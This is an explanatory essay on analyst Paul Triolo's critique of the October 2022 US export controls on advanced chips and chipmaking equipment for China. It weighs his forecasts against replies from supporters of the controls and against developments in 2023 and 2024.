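# Paul Triolo's critique of the October 2022 US chip export controls on China

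## The October 2022 rules and Triolo's standpoint

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and the Americans who help Chinese factories run those machines. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the advisory firm Albright Stonebridge Group, objected that the department had replaced targeted limits with broad denial, which would damage American companies and push China to build its own chip industry. Biden administration officials thought advanced chips mattered so much to weapons and surveillance that the United States could no longer sell China technology only a step or two behind the best.

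### Chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny switches called transistors. Logic chips, such as phone processors and the graphics processors that train AI systems, perform computations. DRAM chips hold data while a computer works and lose it when the power goes off. NAND chips, which are used for storage in phones, keep data without power.

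Chipmakers group their manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes and name them in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a more advanced chip, though the number no longer matches any one dimension on the silicon. At around 16 or 14 nm, most makers of logic chips also switched from flat ("planar") transistors to ones that stand up from the surface like fins. DRAM makers quote the half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern. NAND makers count layers, because they gain capacity mainly by stacking memory cells.

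A chip factory, or fab, repeatedly deposits thin films on a silicon wafer, prints patterns on them with light, etches the patterns in and inspects the result. The printing step, lithography, is the hardest to master. Most fabs do it with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

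A fab needs its toolmakers long after it buys their machines. The toolmakers' engineers install and tune the machines, replace worn parts and update the control software. Without this help, a machine drifts out of adjustment and the yield, the share of chips that work, falls. Toolmakers also develop new manufacturing processes with their customers over several generations of product. Triolo stressed this joint work in *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* (*American Affairs*, 2021), adding that the resulting knowledge is very hard to copy or steal. According to Triolo, American companies held 70 or 80 percent of the market for most of the equipment types in which Chinese toolmakers were trying to compete. A government with authority over those companies can therefore hurt a Chinese fab even if it already owns every machine it needs.

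### Controls before October 2022

Until 2022 Washington mostly targeted particular companies or particular uses. Its main instrument was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, in May 2019. The listing left a gap, because Huawei designed its own chips and had them made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, to any factory producing chips for Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that then had 54 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

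The department treated SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, more gently. It added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020 but adopted a presumption of denial (a policy of refusing licences unless there is a strong reason to grant them) only for equipment unique to nodes below about 10 nm. SMIC was not making chips at those nodes, so *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* predicted little effect on its current production but a possibly large one on its research. The United States had also pressed the Dutch government to block an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered, but China could still buy a good deal of older technology.

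Other limits depended on a military user. On 31 August 2022 Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The government said it was worried that the chips might reach a military end user, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in its *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022), traced the requirement to a long-standing provision on military end uses, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. Yet this letter covered every sale of the chips to China, whoever the buyer was, so the department was already using a military end-use provision to impose something close to a countrywide ban. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both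 computing speed and chip-to-chip communication, according to the filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, set out the doctrine two weeks later. In his remarks at the Global Emerging Technologies Summit on 16 September 2022, he described the old policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed only to stay a couple of generations ahead. Under such a policy, the technology China could buy improved as the most advanced technology improved. Sullivan rejected this approach for advanced logic and memory chips, where he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls, besides being preventive, could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, degrade its forces.

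### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the new controls. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), called them "a series of targeted updates". The law firm Covington, in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), called them a "sweeping change". The bureau's legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), partly supports both descriptions, because the technical thresholds are precise and fairly high but the rules apply to a very wide range of goods, services and people.

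**Chips.** From 21 October, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, and its links at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it only just meets both thresholds. The H100 is well above both. Slowing a chip below either threshold took it outside the rule. Nvidia then made a less sophisticated A100 for Chinese customers, as Lim (2023) reported in *How TSMC and other firms making the most advanced semiconductors are getting a reprieve*.

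A new foreign direct product rule extended the controls to chips above the thresholds if they were made abroad with specified US technology, including Chinese-designed chips. Another covered parts for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau also tightened the limits on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek.

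**Equipment.** This part took effect at once, on 7 October. It put on the control list certain tools for advanced chipmaking that only American companies produced. More important for most Chinese fabs, it required a licence for anything under US export jurisdiction, down to a spare part, if the exporter knew it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility making any of the following:

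- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors
- NAND chips with 128 layers or more
- DRAM chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less

Exporters needed a licence to send chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology to a fab even if they did not know what it made. The rule also covered components for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking equipment.

These thresholds were close to the level Chinese production had already reached. In early 2021 Triolo had put the country's logic manufacturing at around 14 nm and reported that YMTC, its leading NAND maker, expected to reach high-volume production of 128-layer chips later that year. The 2020 SMIC listing had mostly restricted nodes the company had yet to reach, but the October 2022 rules affected production lines that were already running, which were vulnerable because they depended on parts and servicing.

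From 12 October, **US persons** needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service even equipment outside US export jurisdiction, if they knew it would help make chips at a fab above the same thresholds. For example, the rule covers an American engineer who maintains a Japanese machine at such a fab in Wuhan for a Japanese toolmaker, even though the equipment controls might not cover the machine. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees and others with protected status, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

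The legal basis for this was unusual. A 2018 export control law lets the government regulate Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles and a few similar programmes, but existing controls generally applied only when the American knew of the forbidden use. The bureau argued that this was now hard to know because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry. It therefore gave public notice that support for advanced chip production could contribute to such programmes, and required a licence whether or not anyone could tell where the chips would go.

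The bureau set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs. It promised to judge applications case by case for fabs owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries. The case-by-case review still alarmed the South Korean chipmakers, since Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi, and both would have had to seek approval for each delivery of equipment. Within days, The Korea Times (2022) reported that the bureau had given SK Hynix a one-year exemption by letter. Caixin's *Global Chipmakers Win Waiver to Use Lower-Tech U.S. Products in Chinese Factories* (2022) reported the same for Samsung, TSMC and Intel. The American government extended these exemptions in 2023. SMIC and YMTC received no such exemption, so the rules treated similarly equipped fabs in China differently depending on who owned them.

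### The government's reasons

The bureau first argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help China model nuclear explosions, design hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, jam enemy signals and surveil its citizens. It said smaller nodes mattered because they give faster, more efficient computation and denser storage. On chipmaking equipment, it also objected to China being able to produce such chips "indigenously" at all. Preventing that is a much broader aim than keeping particular chips from the Chinese army.

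Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge, tied the rules directly to Sullivan's September speech in a public briefing that the department posted as *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). She said the bureau had drawn the measures narrowly to affect commerce as little as possible. But someone who asked how the rules defined artificial intelligence was told that they did not define it. The controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, so a Chinese hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese missile laboratory.

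On 12 October Sullivan gave the policy the name that stuck, "small yard, high fence", which means restricting few technologies but restricting those tightly. In his remarks that day on the administration's National Security Strategy, he credited the phrase to years of use at think tanks, universities and conferences, then said, "We are now implementing it." The slogan gave critics a standard to hold the rules to. The restrictions were clearly tight, but it was much more open to argument whether rules that took in most of the supply chain for advanced chips could be called narrow.

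### Triolo's background and his 2021 assessment

Triolo began as an engineer at a chip-testing company in Silicon Valley, then spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power, according to DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*, a profile by his employer's parent company. He then founded the technology practice at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, before moving to Albright Stonebridge, where he leads on technology policy. He has also taken part in unofficial US–China talks on chips and export controls, as the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo* records. Albright Stonebridge advises semiconductor companies among many other clients, according to The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*, so the firm may have had a commercial interest in how the controls turned out.

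*The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* is the best record of what Triolo believed before the October 2022 rules, and it emphasizes China's weaknesses. China accounted for nearly a third of world demand for chips, but its own suppliers could meet only around a tenth of that demand. Its two main toolmakers each had about 1 percent or less of the market for etching machines. SMEE, its leading lithography company, could handle the 90 nm node, while ASML's machines were supporting volume production at 7 and 5 nm. Triolo concluded that without EUV, Chinese manufacturing would stay "essentially frozen" at around 14 nm. He thought SMIC might push its DUV machines to 7 nm for some layers of a chip but would struggle to get commercial yields. He did not think China could realistically rebuild the whole supply chain at home. He expected uneven progress over "at least a decade or more", quicker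 in chip design and packaging than in manufacturing and materials.

He was just as sure that Beijing would keep trying. It had begun a programme in 2018 to replace foreign components in critical information systems, had opened a new stock market that channelled money to chip companies, and in 2020 had offered chipmakers tax holidays of up to ten years. Much of the state's effort was thus under way before the October 2022 rules, partly in response to earlier controls, which makes it harder to blame later Chinese efforts on those rules.

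Triolo distinguished the Chinese state from Chinese companies. He wrote that companies competing on world markets, left to themselves, preferred the best chips and tools available, whatever their country of origin. Some American industry officials were already warning that export controls would push Chinese buyers to design US technology out of their supply chains, and that American companies would lose the sales that paid for their research. When Triolo reported this argument in 2021, he mostly attributed it to others. The October 2022 rules gave Chinese buyers a far stronger reason to replace US technology, as Beijing had been asking them to do.

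## What Triolo argued in autumn 2022

Triolo criticised the controls in two articles, one just before 7 October and one late that month. The first was about AI chips, because Washington had by then disclosed only its licence letters to Nvidia and its American rival AMD. In the second, he worried more about the rules on equipment and American engineers, which he thought could stop Chinese factories that were already running.

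### The case against the chip ban

In *New U.S chip rules could be very bad*, published by The China Project, Triolo did not dispute that the government had a military concern. Chinese supercomputers could simulate hypersonic weapons, and smaller clusters of AI chips let researchers test such work cheaply before running it on a large machine. He was more worried about how far the controls would reach. Industry advocates had spent years urging a "small yard, high fence", and he wrote that the ban "certainly represents a challenge to this approach". The Commerce Department had not said whether it meant to restrict only graphics processors or any chip that could support AI. The broader restriction could cover Intel's advanced processors, Google's in-house AI chips and many others.

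Triolo correctly guessed that the Commerce Department would define the restricted chips by their performance. He called this "a moving target" because chips keep improving, and he asked whether the government would release a chip once it was no longer cutting edge. Under the old sliding scale it would have, but the October controls left little prospect of that. Senior officials conceded in a briefing that the limits could become more restrictive as technology outpaced them, according to The New York Times' *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China’s Access to Chip Technology* (2022). Gregory Allen, who directed AI policy work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the administration intended to hold the thresholds constant so that China would fall further behind. A fixed threshold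 covers a larger share of chips every year, so even narrow controls would expand without any new rule.

Triolo also estimated what the ban would cost the chip industry. Nvidia had warned investors that it could lose $400 million in a quarter if Chinese customers refused its alternative products. He divided that by Nvidia's 2021 revenue from China, $7.1 billion, and got 5.6 percent. He then applied that percentage to the industry's $85.4 billion of chip sales to China, which gave a loss of $4.8 billion.

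Triolo said he was extending Nvidia's loss to everyone "rather cheekily", and the caveat was warranted. The biggest sellers on his list were Qualcomm, Intel and Texas Instruments, which mostly sold China phone chips, computer processors and simple analogue parts that the ban did not touch. He admitted that he did not know what share of the $85.4 billion came from AI chips. Including the unaffected sales made his figure too high, but he also made it too low by comparing one quarter's loss with a full year's revenue. Four such quarters would cost Nvidia $1.6 billion, or 22.5 percent of its China revenue. Applying that percentage to the $85.4 billion gives about $19 billion, though neither this figure nor his is much use as a forecast.

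His argument about competitors was better. He wrote that if American companies left the market, others would take their place, such as the British startup Graphcore, which marketed its chip as a rival to the A100. Beijing would also invest heavily in Chinese designers such as Biren and Enflame. He doubted that money would be enough, because programmers had built their work around Nvidia's software and a Chinese competitor would have to persuade them to switch.

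Triolo expected further controls on Chinese companies that used foreign factories. He wrote that it would be inconsistent to stop Nvidia selling to China while letting Chinese designers have TSMC make the replacements. The October 2022 rules did restrict these companies, through a new foreign direct product rule. That rule also applied to foreign designers, which weakened his Graphcore example.

He was less accurate about the form of the equipment controls. On 4 October he told the Financial Times (2022) that the government wanted "granular control" over American chipmaking technology, with a veto over its use by specific Chinese companies. Three days later the department instead restricted all Chinese factories above certain technical levels, without naming any. Triolo responded with his best-known remark, that the United States had "essentially declared war" on China's ability to use high-performance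 computing for economic and security gains. The China Project's *New U.S. chip rules* (2022) carried the quotation on 10 October without crediting another newspaper. He was talking about high-performance computing, not the Chinese economy or even China's whole chip industry.

### The threat to working factories

Triolo's late-October article, which the Washington trade association WITA posted on its website, is the fullest statement of his case. He began with the thresholds for logic, NAND and DRAM, arguing that the department had picked them to freeze SMIC, YMTC and CXMT roughly where they stood. He thought this part was clever because the department could keep the three companies from moving up to more valuable products by restricting eleven further types of equipment, along with their parts and software.

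He also complained that some of the restrictions covered technology well behind the leading edge, and he saw no real national security justification for them. He was right that the technology was old, since Intel began mass-producing 14 nm chips in 2014, according to Allen. But an eight-year-old process can still make militarily useful chips, and Triolo did not go through the government's claims about weapons and surveillance to show why 14 nm was the wrong threshold.

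Triolo considered the US persons rule the most important part of the package. SMIC had already gone more than two years without the most advanced lithography machines, but he wrote that losing the engineers who maintained its existing machines was a completely different matter. Chinese companies had probably stockpiled spare parts, much as Huawei stockpiled chips before TSMC cut it off, but he doubted that parts alone would keep every production line running. One industry executive told him that a company like YMTC could keep going for three months at most without updates and other support from toolmakers. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives some reason to take it seriously, reporting that many of these machines need maintenance every couple of days.

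The lack of a list of restricted factories made things worse. An exporter can look up a customer on the Entity List, which gives names and addresses, but the October 2022 rules gave only technical levels, and an official had said the department would not name the factories that exceeded them. Triolo reasoned that any advanced work at a site could "taint" the rest of it, so a toolmaker whose customer made mostly older chips had to worry about what else the customer might be doing in the same building. He reported that American toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had responded by pulling their support staff from virtually all the Chinese factories they served.

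If the suppliers' withdrawal had lasted, the rules would have shut down much more of China's industry than their text required. But Triolo wrote that the companies were halting support "at least temporarily". On 17 October, *Western Suppliers Cut Ties with Chinese Chipmakers as U.S. Curbs Bite* (Whalen, 2022) reported lawyers' view that suppliers commonly suspend exports broadly after new American restrictions, then resume some once they understand the rules. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of how much the rules would restrict in the long run, though it is good evidence of confusion in the first weeks.

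### What he predicted

Triolo made the following predictions in the late-October article, some much more firmly than others:

- American toolmakers would take a hit that was "sure to be substantial". Lam had already estimated that it would lose up to $2.5 billion in 2023.
- SMIC, YMTC and CXMT might be unable to keep some production lines running. Even Chinese companies making older chips would struggle to attract investment, because they now faced a ceiling on future upgrades. Apple had just dropped YMTC as a supplier.
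- Foreign-owned factories in China would gradually fall behind. A one-year exemption was little help to Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC when companies plan new technology five to ten years ahead.
- Japan and the Netherlands were unlikely to join soon, with prospects "dim at present". Chinese companies would very likely ask Japanese toolmakers and ASML to keep supporting their 16/14 nm production.
- Chinese factories could potentially use the equipment they already had to make 7 nm chips, as SMIC had done.
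- Foreign suppliers would design American technology out of their products to escape American jurisdiction.

The SMIC example was a problem for any policy of freezing China at 14 nm. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher had drawn attention to it three weeks before the rules, in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), citing a July finding by the firm TechInsights that SMIC had made 7 nm chips with tools meant for 14 nm and above. In 2021 Triolo had thought this technically possible but doubted that SMIC could get commercial yields. He did not discuss yields in his new article, so he had not withdrawn that doubt.

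Triolo wrote that the rules could mean "short-term pain" for China's chip industry but "long-term gain" as foreign suppliers adjusted and found ways around some of the controls. He expected those suppliers to produce most of the gain, and he put a question mark after the phrase in his subheading. This is narrower than predicting that China would soon build every tool itself. A Chinese factory that replaces an American machine with a Japanese one has escaped Washington's control but still depends on a foreign supplier.

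Sheehan made a similar forecast and explained more of the reasoning. He argued that chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working together, but that China's best companies had little reason to work with weaker Chinese partners while designers could use TSMC and factories could buy foreign machines. The controls would force them to. Sheehan expected devastating effects for one to three years, then alternative supplies of equipment and components within four to ten, probably more because foreign companies would remove American parts than because of Chinese inventions. He cited satellites as a precedent. The American share of satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later, after Washington restricted them. The comparison shows that buyers of a very complicated product can find other sellers within ten years, though it does not separate the effect of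 the controls from ordinary competition.

Triolo thought commentators on Chinese retaliation focused too much on rare earths and battery minerals. China also made a large share of the world's display screens, and it was a major producer of older chips and of chip packaging, the step that encloses a finished chip and connects it to a circuit board. An iPhone or an AI server needs dozens of cheap chips besides its main processor, so Beijing could hold up expensive American products by withholding those chips. He did not say that Beijing would retaliate this way. It had been very reluctant to act against American companies in China, and with the Chinese economy already weak from COVID and a global downturn, he saw no low-risk option for it.

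In December, Triolo wrote that China's response was still unclear. He said so in the opening lines of The China Project's *The U.S. deals another blow to China's chip industry*, although the article ran under a headline about a trillion-yuan plan from Beijing. The article concerned a newer round of controls, in which the Commerce Department added 36 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022). It should therefore not count as part of his reaction to the October rules.

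Triolo hedged his October forecasts too. He pointed out that the controls on Huawei, a single company, had taken more than two years to show their full effect. He thought some press reports and Chinese social media posts had almost certainly exaggerated the damage. He rejected the claim that Washington had forced every American in China's chip industry to resign, and said it was not yet clear that a mass departure would happen. He repeated a report that YMTC had told an emergency government meeting that its operations were in jeopardy, but added that the company denied being called to one.

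### Replies from supporters of the controls

Allen published his defence of the rules within days of their release. He began with the argument that a chip ban would help China, and he called its reasoning sound. Chinese designers of AI chips could not win customers from Nvidia, which by one estimate had 95 percent of the Chinese market, and without customers they could not afford to catch up. Banning Nvidia's sales would give them those customers. Allen answered that this would have been a good objection if the government had stopped at its August letters to Nvidia and AMD.

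He argued that the October 2022 rules stopped a Chinese chip designer at each later step. A company that took over Nvidia's customers would still need design software, and the leading programs were American. It would also need a factory, but foreign factories could not make its high-end chips without risking their access to American equipment, and Chinese factories could no longer buy the American tools for advanced production. Chinese toolmakers trying to build those tools would have to do without American components. Allen thought they would be "starting from scratch" in trying to match seven decades of accumulated work.

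This is a strong reply to the worry about Chinese chip designers but a much weaker one to Triolo's point about foreign suppliers, because every step depends on American technology remaining irreplaceable. Allen himself called American equipment irreplaceable "at least for now". He also called the rules "fundamentally unilateral" and expected winning over the allies to be a major challenge.

In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf (2022) argued that nobody could forecast the effects of waiting well enough to pick a better moment for the controls. Rasser was at the Center for a New American Security, and Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama. They were replying to some critics who thought Washington should wait, since AI developers would need ever more computing power and a later ban would therefore hurt China more.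 They said that researchers might find ways to train AI with less computing power, and that Chinese companies could rent computers abroad, which the rules mostly allowed.

They had "little doubt" that the controls would make Beijing keener on self-sufficiency, but they did not expect it to succeed just by trying harder. China had fallen well short of the production targets it set in 2015, and it lacked machines, components and experienced people. They conceded far more about foreign suppliers. They called the risk that companies would remove American content "a realistic concern" and said the administration had taken "a calculated risk". Tokyo Electron of Japan and the Dutch company ASM International could build substitutes for the restricted American tools within months, so China might have them as early as 2023. Japanese and Dutch engineers could also legally do the repair work that the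 US persons rule now barred Americans from doing.

Much of that is consistent with Triolo's views. His main disagreement with Rasser and Wolf was over whether US allies would join the controls. Triolo thought the prospects were dim, while Rasser and Wolf saw room for optimism and cited a press report that a deal on equipment could come as early as January 2023. But even they doubted that allied governments would restrict what their own engineers did in China, and they said the long-term effect of the controls would depend on whether those governments did so.

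### Was it "broad denial"?

"Broad denial" is a reasonable summary of Triolo's complaint that the government had moved from restricting particular companies and military users to restricting a whole country, though he did not use the phrase in either article. Supporters of the rules described them in similar terms. Hille and Sevastopulo (2022), in *US Hits China with Sweeping Tech Export Controls*, quoted Rasser as saying that the strategy was "to deny China the capability to indigenise its semiconductor industry". Allen praised the policy as "astutely targeted" and, in the same report, described it as strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill".

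Allen gave a reason for abandoning narrower limits. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best server chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres. The National University of Defense Technology kept buying them through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. A ban on military buyers achieves little if the government cannot tell which buyers are fronts for the army. Triolo proposed no solution to this problem in either of his two articles, and that is probably the biggest gap in his case.

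The phrase is misleading, though, if it means that China lost access to chips in general. China could still buy powerful graphics processors for game consoles and other single machines, because the rules covered only chips that also exchanged data very quickly. Allen estimated that the thresholds affected a relatively small part of the market. Factories making older logic chips, at 28 nm for example, could still buy most American equipment if the seller knew what they produced. Triolo acknowledged that the department seemed to be trying to spare this older production but doubted it would succeed, citing mainly the toolmakers' withdrawal in those first weeks.

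The rules were fairly permissive for Chinese factories buying American equipment to make older chips, but they restricted Chinese companies trying to replace that equipment much more broadly. Rasser and Wolf noted that the restriction on American parts for Chinese toolmakers applied whatever generation of chip their machines would make. A Chinese company building a machine for a 90 nm factory could therefore lose its American components, even though the factory could still buy an American machine.

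Both sets of defenders saw a danger in leaving older chips out of the controls. Allen thought China might now try to gain leverage through them, and Rasser and Wolf warned that China could undercut foreign producers of 28 nm chips on price until carmakers and electronics companies depended on Chinese supply. Triolo had already named older chips as something Beijing might withhold in retaliation.

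## How chipmakers and US allies responded in 2023 and 2024

YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND chips, was the first company to show how much damage the October 2022 rules could do. The Commerce Department also put YMTC on the Entity List that December, and the company laid off thousands of employees in January 2023, as Triolo recounted in American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (spring 2024). But YMTC kept operating, so the executive who had predicted that a company like it would last three months at most without its toolmakers' support was either too pessimistic or underestimated how much support it would still get.

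YMTC turned to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC for spare parts, and Dutch and Japanese engineers did not have to leave Chinese factories when the Americans did. In American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (November 2024), Triolo cited industry reports that YMTC was apparently supplying the storage chips in Huawei's Pura 70 phone by 2024. The controls still set the company back. Gregory Allen, who had defended the rules in 2022, wrote in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (late 2024) that US controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND manufacturing, though he left open how long the setback would last.

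### The deal with Japan and the Netherlands

Washington had been discussing equipment controls with Tokyo and The Hague for nearly two years before October 2022. According to Triolo, both governments wanted any limits on particular factories to start at 10 nm. Reports of SMIC's 7 nm chips alarmed the Defense Department in the summer of 2022, Washington set its own limit at 16/14 nm, and the talks broke down.

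In late January 2023 the three governments reached a tentative agreement, which was probably only verbal. Triolo had called the prospects "dim" three months earlier, so he was wrong about the timing. Rasser and Wolf were right to cite a report that a deal could come in January.

The agreement was much weaker than the American rules, though. Japan and the Netherlands would adopt similar controls on equipment, but their companies could apparently keep staff at Chinese factories until they had completed their contracts. Neither country's existing export law easily allowed rules on its citizens' work or on what a particular factory makes. Both countries also doubted the need to restrict memory chips. The agreement therefore left open the servicing gap that Rasser and Wolf had worried about.

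### The Mate 60

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm main processor that SMIC had made using DUV machines. These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is too long to print the closest-packed lines of a 7 nm chip in a single exposure. Factories get around this with multi-patterning. They split a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones, then print and etch them in turn on the same layer. Alternatively, they print widely spaced lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, leaving two lines for each one printed. Every extra round requires more etching and deposition and adds another chance of misalignment, so costs rise and yields tend to fall.

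TSMC had used DUV machines for critical layers of its 7 nm chips before it had EUV, and SMIC had made 7 nm chips before the October 2022 rules. SMIC already owned the machines, and in mid-2023 it asked ASML to speed up deliveries of more. The phone is better evidence that the rules failed to stop SMIC's advanced production lines than that they spurred SMIC to invent anything.

It was also some way from self-sufficiency. Triolo thought that, besides ASML's machines, Huawei had probably relied on Western design software licensed in 2019 and stockpiled memory chips from SK Hynix of South Korea. His 2021 doubt about commercial yields also still had some basis. In his November 2024 American Affairs article, he cited reports that only 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips had worked that summer, and guessed that this had risen to about 40 percent by October. That estimate is hard to interpret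 because the research firm TechInsights had just taken apart a system with 910B chips and suggested that TSMC had made them. Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, may have ordered them for Huawei, though it denied doing so.

### Tighter rules in 2023 and 2024

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling China the slowed-down chips it had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The department removed the threshold for links between chips and based its limits only on computing power, both in total and per unit of chip area. It also restricted some of ASML's older DUV machines, including a series that TSMC had once used to make 7 nm chips.

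In December 2024 the department added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly) and more types of chipmaking equipment. It claimed authority over more equipment made abroad, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had their own controls. Triolo, who described the package shortly before its release, thought the exemption gave the Japanese and Dutch governments political cover with Beijing, while Washington expected them to tighten their own restrictions over time.

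American companies complained that Washington was "moving the goalposts". According to Triolo's spring 2024 American Affairs article, even Chinese factories that could still buy Western machines were preparing production lines without them, because they expected to lose access later.

### How Chinese toolmakers could gain

In his 2024 articles, Triolo described how the controls could strengthen the Chinese toolmakers that Washington wanted to hold back. Like Sheehan in 2022, he noted that Chinese factories preferred foreign machines while they could buy them. This kept Chinese toolmakers from improving their machines, since they need working factories to find the faults. When factories lose access to American machines, they have to test Chinese ones in production. The toolmakers then fix the faults and sell the improved machines to other factories, and the revenue pays for research on the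 next models.

Triolo spelled out the effect of sales on research mainly for Western toolmakers such as Lam, which would lose revenue. By the same reasoning, extra sales should help research at Chinese toolmakers such as Naura.

His main example was Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines and had replaced American equipment at YMTC. Naura projected that its 2023 revenue would rise 42 to 57 percent. The article dates this projection to January 2023, but the news report it cites appeared in January 2024, so Naura made the estimate after the year had ended.

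That growth is hard to attribute to the October 2022 rules. CSIS's Allen found that Chinese toolmakers had also grown rapidly before the controls, and that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. About 18 percent of Naura's revenue came from equipment for batteries and solar panels. Chinese toolmakers were also still small. Allen put their share of the equipment bought in China in 2023 at 9.6 percent, and their share of the world market at 3.2 percent. The research firm Bernstein estimated their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent, but by either estimate foreign companies sold most of the equipment there.

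The October 2022 rules also cut Chinese toolmakers off from much of the American help they had been getting, so Triolo's mechanism works only if the gain from the extra customers outweighs this loss.

Triolo conceded that China still had far to go. He cited a Chinese investment firm's November 2022 estimate that domestic suppliers provided under 2 percent of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat a wafer before printing, and about 30 percent of the least advanced. Nobody had restricted these chemicals yet, but Chinese factories depended overwhelmingly on Japan for them. He also wrote that SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, was considerably behind ASML, and that SMIC would probably not get beyond 5 nm with the DUV machines it had. He thought China's industry was unlikely to "catch up" with the rest of the world, but predicted that Chinese companies would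 find methods that worked well enough.

Chinese companies' progress in replacing foreign chipmaking tools is difficult to check. SMIC and its partners had built what the industry called "Non-A" lines, which used no American equipment but still relied on ASML or Canon for lithography. Triolo's information about these lines came largely from unnamed insiders. In December 2023, one of SMEE's state-owned backers announced on social media that SMEE had developed a 28 nm lithography machine, then removed the post. In May 2024, China's semiconductor industry association warned insiders not to give technical information to the media or outside consultants.

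### What the controls cost American companies

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated how US restrictions on Chinese customers affect their American suppliers. They collected every addition of a Chinese organisation to the Entity List and two similar Commerce Department lists, then used supply-chain records to identify each organisation's American suppliers. For 156 suppliers and 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, they compared the supplier's share price with what a standard stock-market model predicted.

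The shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than the model predicted, or $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them. The economists also compared suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 7.1 percent. They dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that these customers would pass the goods on, and did not find enough new customers elsewhere over the next three years to make up for the loss. The economists found no robust fall in capital spending.

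These results support Triolo's general point that export controls hurt the companies whose technology they protect. But they don't measure the cost of the October 2022 rules, which restricted types of chips and factories across all of China. The sample covers many industries and ends in 2022. The $130 billion is lost market value, not lost sales, and reflects what investors expected to happen.

Toolmakers' actual sales looked much better. CSIS's Allen found that the combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate).

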